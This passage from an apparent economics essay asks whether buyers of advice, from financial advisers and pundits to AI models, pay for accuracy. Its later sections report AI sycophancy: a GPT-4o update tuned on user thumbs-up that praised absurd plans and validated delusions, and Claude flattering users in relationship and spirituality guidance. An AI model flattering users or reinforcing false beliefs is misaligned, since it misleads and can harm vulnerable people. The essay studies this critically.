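Advisers may also have helped in ways that returns relative to a benchmark don't measure. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 2015 that people pay financial advisers for the confidence to take risks. Someone who would otherwise have left everything in a savings account might gain from owning shares, even through an overpriced fund, and the reassurance would then be worth paying for. But this can't justify choosing a bad adviser over a good one who is equally reassuring. Before fees,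 clients of the advisers whose personal portfolios did worst earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the advisers whose portfolios did best.

### Pundits

Viewers reward pundits with attention, and most never act on a forecast about a distant election or war, so they have little reason to remember whether it came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such forecasts by collecting thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts over about 20 years, and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

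*Expert Political Judgment* explains that the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a government might lose strength at the next election, keep it or gain it. Tetlock could then check whether outcomes that experts thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and whether the experts gave higher probabilities to what happened than to what didn't.

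Most of the experts were overconfident. Philip Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. In *The problem with punditry*, he describes how those who made dramatic predictions did far worse. Optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

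Tetlock calls experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs made more mistakes but got more hits on Google, which he used as a rough measure of fame. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) makes the stronger claim that the more famous the experts were, the worse they performed.

A bold style could both attract attention and cause errors. Alternatively, fame might make forecasters less accurate if interviewers keep asking them for certainty. The link between fame and error doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would make fame a poor guide to choosing an adviser. Buyers with money at stake also favored confident advice in Radzevick and Moore's experiment.

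Tetlock doesn't think audiences necessarily prefer entertainment to truth. No country has a widely trusted way of scoring experts' predictions, so viewers can't see how much accuracy they give up when they choose the more exciting expert. He suggests that published track records would lead people to read more accurate forecasters and make pundits more humble. The Osaka experiments give some reason to doubt this, since feedback did little to stop overpayment, but a pundit's audience currently starts with much less information than the participants did.

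### Newspapers

Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model showed how rational readers can reward agreement. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), they set out to measure how much real newspapers cater to their readers, and scored US dailies by how closely their language resembled that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. For example, a newspaper that writes "death tax" sounds more Republican than one that writes "estate tax".

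They then used circulation figures by zip code to estimate demand. Readers clearly preferred newspapers that shared their politics, and these preferences explained about 20% of the variation in slant. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, which is substantial for a measure as crude as word choice. Who owned a newspaper mattered much less. Newspapers therefore seem to slant their language partly because doing so increases sales.

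But a slanted newspaper can still be accurate. "Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, and a newspaper can report the rate correctly under either name. Readers might also learn more from a newspaper they are willing to read. The study supports the idea that sellers of information adapt to what buyers already believe, but it doesn't show how many facts buyers lose as a result.

Most US dailies have no direct local competitor, as NBER's *Ideology in the News Media* notes, so the data also can't show whether competition would have pulled newspapers towards the middle or, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, further apart.

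### Price and ratings for ordinary products

Advice may be unusually hard to judge, so ordinary products such as toasters and tyres offer a useful comparison. In 1987, Gerard Tellis and Birger Wernerfelt reviewed studies that compared product prices with test results and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between price and quality. If price and quality follow bell curves, the more expensive of two competing products is the better one about 59% of the time. Tellis and Wernerfelt argued that the correlation should be higher where more buyers are well informed, which fits the theory that price signals quality.

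Some of the premium people pay for well-known brands seems to come from a lack of information. Linnainmaa and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which pharmacists and chefs were less likely than other people to buy national brands instead of cheaper store brands, presumably because they knew more about what the products contained.

User ratings are no better than prices as a guide to product quality. *Navigating by the stars*, by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The product with the higher average rating also had the higher test score only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Ratings didn't predict resale prices either, although reliable products should keep more of their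 value. Price predicted the test scores better than ratings did (daimacho, *The Daily Stat from Harvard Business*, 2015).

The researchers had 344,157 ratings, or about 270 per product. Many products had far fewer, and small samples explain some of the weak result. But more ratings can't remove an error that most buyers share. Ratings were higher for expensive products and premium brands than their test scores justified, so buyers may have rated the brand along with the product. The earlier calculations, in which averaging many people's judgements ranked two AI advisers correctly, assumed that people's errors were independent or at least the same for both advisers. That assumption would fail for a famous or charming adviser, however many users rated it.

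Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, also found only a weak link between ratings and test scores. *Imperfect Progress*, a commentary on the original study, objects that reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge products, and that buyers combine them with other information. Buyers can learn things from a written review that an average score hides, such as that a blender is excellent but loud. They may also give five stars to a cheap blender for being good value when a test laboratory would score it low. Reviews are therefore useful to shoppers, but an overseer can't measure reliability from star ratings alone.

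### When reward follows accuracy

Two of these markets did reward accuracy, at least in part. Skilled fund managers attracted more money, and accurate analysts got better jobs. In both cases the outcome came fairly quickly, and other people could see it and trace it to a particular adviser.

| Adviser | When the outcome appears | How easily buyers can trace it to the adviser | What attracted money or fame |
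|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analyst | Within months | Easily, because rivals forecast the same number | Accuracy and optimism |
| Investment fund | Daily | Fairly easily, though luck can hide skill for years | Skill, for total income but not for fee rates |
| Financial adviser | Over years | With difficulty, because few clients have a benchmark | Many clients stayed despite poor returns |
| Pundit | After years, if ever | Rarely, because nobody keeps score | Boldness and confidence |

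Being able to compare advisers seems especially important. Employers could rank analysts because several forecast the same company's earnings. A financial adviser's client has only one retirement and can't easily find out how another adviser would have managed it.

Good feedback alone didn't ensure that buyers paid for accuracy. Fund investors could look up returns, but those who didn't bother kept paying the worse funds. Brokerage firms knew their analysts' records but rewarded optimism anyway because they earned money from it. Payment tracks accuracy closely only if the buyer also checks the adviser's record and wants accuracy more than anything else the adviser provides.

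### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Judging an AI's accuracy should be much easier than judging a person's, because millions of people use the same AI. Telling an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 88% of the time takes about 2,000 graded answers from each. A human adviser who gives 100 clients two recommendations a year would need ten years to give that many. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users asked only one question a week, it would give that many answers in under two seconds. Someone would still have to know the right answers to grade them, but there would be enough data to distinguish skill from luck.

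An overseer can also ask several AIs the same question, just as several analysts forecast the same company's earnings. To audit advisers, Mullainathan and colleagues had to train people and send them to the advisers' offices. A similar audit of a chatbot needs only a set of messages from supposed users with different beliefs.

Users don't automatically benefit from any of this. A developer may have millions of conversations to study while each user sees only their own, just as a financial firm can see all its clients' returns while each client sees one account. A record also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Hong and Kubik could average three years of an analyst's forecasts because the analyst was the same person throughout, but a chatbot may run on several models under the same name in that time.

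An AI can adapt its manner and its answers to each user, which is the bigger difficulty. The Canadian advisers did this less than one might expect. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the identity of a client's adviser explained more about the client's portfolio than the client's age, income, financial knowledge and risk tolerance. An investigator could therefore learn a lot about an adviser from a few clients. But the accuracy of a chatbot that yields to pressure, like the strongly flattering one in Naveed and Fain's experiment, would depend on who was asking.

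The Canadian results also suggest that sincerity is a poor sign of reliable advice, since the advisers meant well but made the same mistakes as their clients. A developer could remove every incentive to flatter and still have a chatbot that repeats a popular mistake from its training data. An AI has no savings of its own to inspect, so the closest equivalent is to ask the model the same question without the seller's instructions, as Greubel and colleagues did with their misleading chatbot.

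Buyers of AI advice may find it easier than investors do to spot differences in quality. Fund managers compete for the same bargains, so differences in their skill are small compared with the effect of luck. Differences between AI models can be much larger, particularly between an old model and a new one, and a programmer may notice within a day that a new model solves problems the old one couldn't. Judging from markets for human advice, users will probably have more trouble recognizing reliable advice when they can't check it so quickly, as with investments, health or quarrels.

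## What businesses pay for when they buy AI models

Businesses that build software on AI models can judge what they are buying better than almost any other buyers of advice. They can give several models the same task, compare the results with known answers, and often switch models by changing a line of code. Payment should therefore be more likely to track reliability here than elsewhere in the AI market.

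Businesses usually pay for AI models by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Providers set one price for prompt tokens, which the buyer sends, and usually a higher one for completion tokens, which the model writes. In 2025, buyers on the marketplace OpenRouter paid an average of about $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 to $4 per million completion tokens. At prices of $1 and $3, sending a model a 10,000-token document and getting a 1,000-token answer costs 1.3 cents.

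OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models from competing companies and charges a fee of about 5%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's published prices and token counts from July 2023 to December 2025, along with records of which models businesses ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It measures each model's ability with the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups.

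### How closely prices follow test scores

Models with higher scores cost more, but the relationship is weak. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that an extra point on the index went with a price about 4% higher. Scores alone explained 10% of the variation in log prices. That is a correlation of about 0.32, close to the average of 0.27 that Tellis and Wernerfelt found between price and quality for ordinary products. Prices for models with the same score could differ by a factor of up to 100.

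Much of this variation depends on whether a model is open or closed. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so any company with suitable hardware can run the model and sell its output. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell a closed model. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score. The gap is the same in the 2026 version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, whose abstract Taylor (2026) reprints.

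Even so, most buyers in 2025 chose closed models. The introduction to the December 2025 paper puts open models' share of tokens consistently below 30%, but its monthly figures rise from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fall back to 25% by December.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, give a share of about a third for late 2025, based on OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter earns more if businesses think they need access to many models, which is what the study concludes, so its counts are more useful than its interpretations. The study also describes closed models as setting the upper limit of reliability, but the researchers never saw the prompts or answers, so they couldn't have checked whether the answers were right.

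Open models gained a lot of market share in 2026, at least when measured in tokens. In the week ending 22 November, the six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and the three US models handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). Many of the leading Chinese models are open, though these figures don't separate open models from closed ones. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open models handled 56% of tokens in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

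Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open models accounted for 29% of tokens in June but less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic, which sells closed models, accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. Anthropic and OpenAI also dominate AI purchases by American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. Fortune (2026) reports that only 6.1% of those that bought AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models.

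An overseer who counted tokens would therefore rank the models differently from one who counted dollars. Token counts can also mislead because a worse model can use more tokens. Suppose a programmer reruns a request until the code passes its tests. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 1.1, so the worse model will process 80% more tokens for the same work.

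### Which work gets the best models

Buyers pay for more capable models for some kinds of work than for others. In late 2025, the models people used for programming had an average index score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. People also used much weaker models for role-play, in which the model acts as a character, than for programming. The best available model scored above 0.7.

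This fits the theory that buyers pay for quality when they can see it, as programmers usually can. But it would also make sense if every buyer were perfectly informed. A weak model may translate a product description well enough, in which case a better one is worth no more to the buyer.

The prices for legal work are harder to explain. Buyers paid an average of $0.16 per million prompt tokens for legal requests, the lowest figure Demirer and colleagues mention, and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results). Yet a legal mistake can cost more than a poor search ranking. Buyers may pay more for search engine optimisation because a website's owner can watch its ranking change, while few people can tell whether a contract summary has missed a clause. Legal documents are also long, so buyers have a reason to look for cheap tokens, and a few large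 customers using a cheap model could have pulled the average down. The figures also show what buyers paid, not the most they were willing to pay, so a law firm that paid $0.16 might have been willing to pay $10.

A business can test models carefully without testing for accuracy. Role-play accounted for roughly 15% of OpenRouter's tokens, and a company that runs a role-play app mainly wants its users to come back. It can measure return visits precisely and pick the model that produces the most. If its users like flattery, the company will end up paying for models that flatter them. The same could happen when a business buys a model to advise its customers and judges the model by their satisfaction.

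### How quickly buyers change models

Buyers leave old models for new ones. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens. Those same ten handled about 30% in September, and none existed in February. A leading model typically kept its position for only a few months.

Some of this turnover must reflect quality. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025 at almost the same price as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older model immediately fell by about as much as use of the new one rose. The brand had hardly changed either, so buyers presumably moved because they expected better results. But some may have moved only because their software switched to the newest version, and many others kept using the old model.

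A low price can make a model popular just as suddenly. Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap programming model that xAI released in August 2025, gained a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week, helped by partnerships with coding apps and by being free on one of them. Use of the other leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, didn't fall, so the new model seems to have attracted extra use rather than taken it from rivals. Someone who saw only its market share might have thought it was the most reliable programming model available.

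Most businesses also compare models less than they could. More than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of those that used several gave over 90% of their work to one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that firms were trying out the others. A firm that has tested ten models and settled on the best would look the same in these records as one that has never tried another.

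### What the premium for closed models pays for

Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could save by switching from closed models to open ones that cost less and scored higher on the same benchmark. Moving all of that work to the open models would have cut average prices by about 70% and raised average scores by about 14%. Across the whole market, they put the savings at $24.8 billion for 2025. That total extrapolates from about 1% of the market, and Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Still, the pattern of buyers using more expensive, lower-scoring closed models is clear enough to need an explanation.

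One explanation is that closed models are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure. They might invent fewer facts or behave more predictably in long tasks. Their developers may also offer better customer support, and a large company is easier to sue. Because tokens are cheap, a small advantage in reliability could justify a large premium. In the earlier example, a request cost 1.3 cents, so an open model at a tenth of the price would save about 1.2 cents. If the closed model is right 90% of the time and the open one 80%, the closed model is the better buy whenever a mistake costs more than about 12 cents, which can be less than the cost of ten seconds of a programmer's time.

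By the same arithmetic, an advantage of one percentage point is worth the premium if a mistake costs more than about $1.20. So a buyer who pays ten times as much may expect a large gain in reliability or a tiny one, and we can't tell which from the price. Buyers with a million requests a day have more reason to find out how large the gain is, because the more expensive model costs them nearly $12,000 more a day.

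The other explanation is brand and habit. Nagle and Yue suggest that managers may choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. They also met organisations that wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Some buyers seem not to keep up with new releases, since part of the possible saving would come from moving to newer, cheaper closed models. Staying with a familiar model can also be sensible, because a business that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model would have to redo the work for another. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some of a model's early users stay with it far longer than later users. They attribute this to the model fitting those users' needs well, but the effort of switching could have the same effect.

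Sales of identical models can help test the second explanation. Many companies sell the output of the same open model, so differences in the model can't explain why a buyer pays one of them more than another. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity of 1.11, so a seller who cuts its price by 10% processes only about 12% more tokens. If buyers treated these sellers as interchangeable, a slightly lower price would win almost all the business. Some of the 12% increase may even come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a seller automatically, partly by price. Prices for the same model also varied widely.

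However, some sellers are faster or have fewer outages than others, and buyers may reasonably pay more for that. The estimate also comes from day-to-day changes in price, which many businesses would ignore even if they meant to switch eventually. It covers only open models, so it can't show how many buyers would leave a closed model if its price rose.

Programmers' behaviour is the best evidence that the premium for capable AI models pays for real quality. Anthropic's models led in programming for much of 2025 at prices far above those of open models. If the premium were mostly for brand, programmers should have been among the first to stop paying it, just as pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to buy national brands. Quality and reputation probably both explain the premium to some extent, with quality counting for more in programming and reputation for more where results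 are hard to check.

A blind trial could test whether buyers are paying for the brand. If they paid as much for a model before they knew who made it, the brand could not be the reason. AI companies sometimes test unreleased models on OpenRouter under false names, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha". But Optimus Alpha was free, so its popularity doesn't show what anyone would have paid.

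### Test scores and reliable advice

The comparison between open and closed models uses benchmark scores to measure quality, but those scores don't measure how reliable a model's advice is. The eight tests in the Intelligence Index cover areas such as graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions and reasoning over long documents. They are weak evidence of how a model would advise someone on a quarrel with a landlord, or whether it would stick to a correct answer if that person objected. Naveed and Fain's objective and flattering chatbots, for example, differed in accuracy only when users pushed for a wrong answer.

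Demirer and colleagues point out that scores can also overstate ability if a model saw similar questions during training. A point on the index may not mean the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Price would therefore be weak evidence of reliable advice even if it followed test scores exactly.

### Why prices from different dates can't be compared

The price of a given level of ability falls so fast that two prices are comparable only if they come from about the same time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. A buyer who paid $13 for some work last year and one who pays $1 for it today may be getting equally good results. That difference is larger than the tenfold gap between closed and open models.

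Demirer and colleagues found that prices fell even faster for models as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The lowest price for a model at that level dropped about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. The rate depends on the level of ability and on how researchers measure it, so an overseer can't apply a standard correction to old prices.

Comparing prices from the same day can also be misleading, because closed models usually keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. A closed model that was good value at launch may cost 13 times the going rate a year later, and its high price then reflects its age.

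Average prices can also hide improvements in the models businesses use. The average price per token stayed roughly level in 2025, while the median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Businesses were using the fall in prices to buy better models, as the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article explains in a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

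### What even careful buyers can't check

A business can test a model's answers but may be unable to check how many tokens it should be billed for. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and buyers pay for those tokens too. Developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, so only the seller can count its tokens. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, but the seller bills for 5,000 tokens. The buyer pays 25% too much and can't tell from the answer.

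Buyers can be overcharged for visible text too, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that charging by the token gives sellers a reason to report more tokens than the model used. They proposed charging by the character instead, since buyers can count characters themselves. That doesn't help with hidden reasoning, which an outside auditor can count only with the seller's cooperation. If buyers paid by result, the count wouldn't matter, but they would still have to judge the result.

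Buyers may also get a different model from the one they chose. Demirer and colleagues note that a seller can save money by limiting how much text an open model reads at once or running it with less precise arithmetic, either of which can make the answers worse. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked for such changes in 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models. They repeatedly sent the same prompts to each seller and to a copy running Meta's published weights, then tested whether the two sets of answers followed the same statistical pattern. The patterns differed for 11 of the 31 versions.

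A difference in the answers complicates the evidence on identical models, because some buyers who seemed to overpay for the same model may have been avoiding a degraded version of it. But the difference doesn't prove that the answers were less accurate, or that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

This kind of audit works only for open models, because buyers have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with. Buyers of a closed model can save a set of test questions and ask them again every month, which may reveal a change on those questions. If the answers get worse, they still can't tell whether the developer changed the model, gave it less time to reason or sent the questions to a cheaper one.

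## What usage and subscriptions rewarded in consumer chatbots

Consumers rarely test a chatbot as a business would, but the company that runs it can see which versions they like and how often they return. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what its users rewarded, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI chose what to disclose and usually changed several things at once.

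### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model with several reward signals, which are scores that training pushes the model to raise. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

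The new signal seemed sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then checked the new version in several ways:

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
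|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, without live users | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically tested for sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of a few testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

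For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in an A/B test preferred the answers from a new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

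Demand therefore rose for a version that its developer soon judged to be worse. But the test doesn't show that flattery brought people back. Engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory, and users may have returned for those reasons. The test also doesn't show that the new version was less accurate overall, since it could have been better at maths and worse at telling someone that a business plan was bad.

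OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because whether users return the next day is a longer-term measure than thumbs ratings, and it favoured the same version. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept finding the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one.

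### Complaints within days

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. The software developer Simon Willison collected examples, including a conversation in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

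Most people may have liked it, as users in the test had, while a minority complained loudly enough to make the public seem opposed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in a thousand objected, that would be half a million people.

Another possible explanation is that people recognise flattery more easily when they compare conversations. Someone whose plan gets high praise may think the plan is good. If they then see a social media post in which ChatGPT praises a ridiculous plan, they have reason to discount the compliment. People in a small A/B test had little chance to make this comparison.

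The complaints show that obvious flattery can embarrass a company, but not that it makes customers leave. OpenAI said it had monitored early usage and feedback after the launch, but it did not mention a fall in usage in either of its explanations.

The rollback also didn't remove the flattery. Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, including the March version that OpenAI restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The March version is probably the one that Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive than an older GPT-4o but less accurate in its factual claims. If so, it could have done well on the company's tests while becoming less reliable on facts when it argued.

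OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it had done so. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials from US agencies, noted that OpenAI had neither published the benchmarks it used to decide when a model was ready nor arranged for an independent check of its fixes.

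### What a return visit means

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI still treated repeat use as a sign of quality. It said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came to do. But it also tracked how regularly they came back, reasoning that people return to something useful.

Most people who use a chatbot often probably do find it helpful. A person who keeps asking ChatGPT for recipes presumably likes the food. But OpenAI's own research gave it a reason to be careful about treating frequent use as a sign that users are doing well. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them,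 because loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some people whose false beliefs ChatGPT encouraged had been using it for many hours a day, so a company that measured satisfaction only by repeat use would have counted them among its most satisfied customers.

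Such cases would hardly show up in average usage figures. After the release of a later model, GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, the number of users would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percent.

### A more accurate model that some users didn't want

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In OpenAI's tests on typical ChatGPT questions, with web search on for both models, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. GPT-5 was also less validating and better at pushing back against delusions.

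After GPT-5 launched, many users wanted GPT-4o back. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a user who accepted that GPT-5 was stronger at reasoning and coding but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance". The day after the launch, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user could choose it. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

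These users may not have been choosing worse advice. A novelist looking for ideas has little use for a lower rate of factual errors. OpenAI had also removed the old models without notice, so people lost a tool they knew how to use. GPT-5 was less predictable too, because it was a group of models with a router, software that decided which model should answer each question (Fortune, 2025). Any of these could have prompted the protests.

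Ticong (2025) reported in *'We Hear You'* that OpenAI's reversal came amid subscription cancellations. Some people always cancel, so only a rise above the usual number would show that users were willing to give up the service over the change.

On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", because users had found the model too reserved. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

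In November and December, OpenAI let users choose from more personalities and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It made the default model more conversational in January 2026, then more "measured and grounded" in February. These small changes in both directions fit Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that users prefer a certain level of validation and companies try to stay close to it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, and most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). So the protests seem to have come from a small group, and most people were content with a newer and probably more accurate model.

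However, 0.1% probably understates the demand for GPT-4o. Only paying users could select it, and they had to pick it from a menu. OpenAI didn't say whether the figure was a share of paying users or of all users. If it was a share of all users and one in twenty paid, about 2% of paying users were choosing GPT-4o each day. Earlier, when GPT-4o was the default, many people used it without choosing it, so its popularity then was weak evidence that they preferred it. GPT-5.2's popularity is weak evidence for the same reason. GPT-5.2 was also warmer than the first version of GPT-5, so we can't tell from its success whether users had come to value accuracy or OpenAI had changed the model to suit them.

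### Faster answers or better ones

Models that reason before they answer tend to be more accurate on hard questions but can take minutes. GPT-5's router sent questions to such a model when reasoning seemed likely to help. Altman said this raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing questions this way for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They then got the quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users because people disliked waiting. If that is right, the router made the product less popular even though it gave people better answers.

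But this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and OpenAI may instead have wanted to save money. Reasoning costs more to supply, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change that way. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, which fits either explanation, because their fees help pay for the computing and they may also have harder questions that are worth waiting for. OpenAI said that it wanted to "maximize choice" and that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

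The effect on the number of daily users also can't have been very large unless people were extremely impatient. The router moved about 6% of free users to reasoning models, at least at first. For the number of daily free users to fall by 1%, about one in six of the people it moved would have had to leave.

A less noticed change provides better evidence that users want speed. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2's reasoning version spent on an answer at two settings, because "users prefer faster responses". This affected people who had deliberately chosen reasoning. The company made another small cut in February. Shorter thinking also saves money, so OpenAI again had a second motive, but it said it had observed the preference.

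Preferring a faster answer to a more accurate one can be sensible. Suppose reasoning raises a model's accuracy on a yes/no question from 80% to 90%. By the formula for the value of advice, the improvement is worth a tenth of the stake. If the user has to wait two minutes and values their time at $15 an hour, the wait costs $0.50, so waiting is worthwhile only when at least $5 depends on the answer. Most casual questions probably have less than that at stake.

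An overseer could still draw the wrong conclusion from usage figures. If the faster, less accurate version attracts more daily users, it will rank higher, even though nobody has made a mistake. The people with a lot at stake will be a small part of the total, and some of them won't know that a slower, better answer was available.

### Flattery where advice is hardest to check

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has found sycophancy in its own product. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Counting each user only once left about 639,000 conversations, of which about 38,000 were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. An automatic grader then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by giving undeserved praise or abandoning its position when the user objected.

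| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

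Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, those six extra percentage points would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a point. The subject itself must matter more than how often users push back, perhaps because users give only one side of a story, which Claude can't check.

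Users often can't check the advice, especially on spiritual questions. Flattery was therefore most common where users were least likely to find out that it had misled them, and where repeat use is the weakest evidence of good advice.

Some users also told Claude that they came to an AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. They may keep coming back to a poor adviser because they have no other. Only 22% of people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, though others may have looked without mentioning it.

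Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. One difficult test continued real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already flattered the user. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, and that the grader, also a version of Claude, may have made mistakes.

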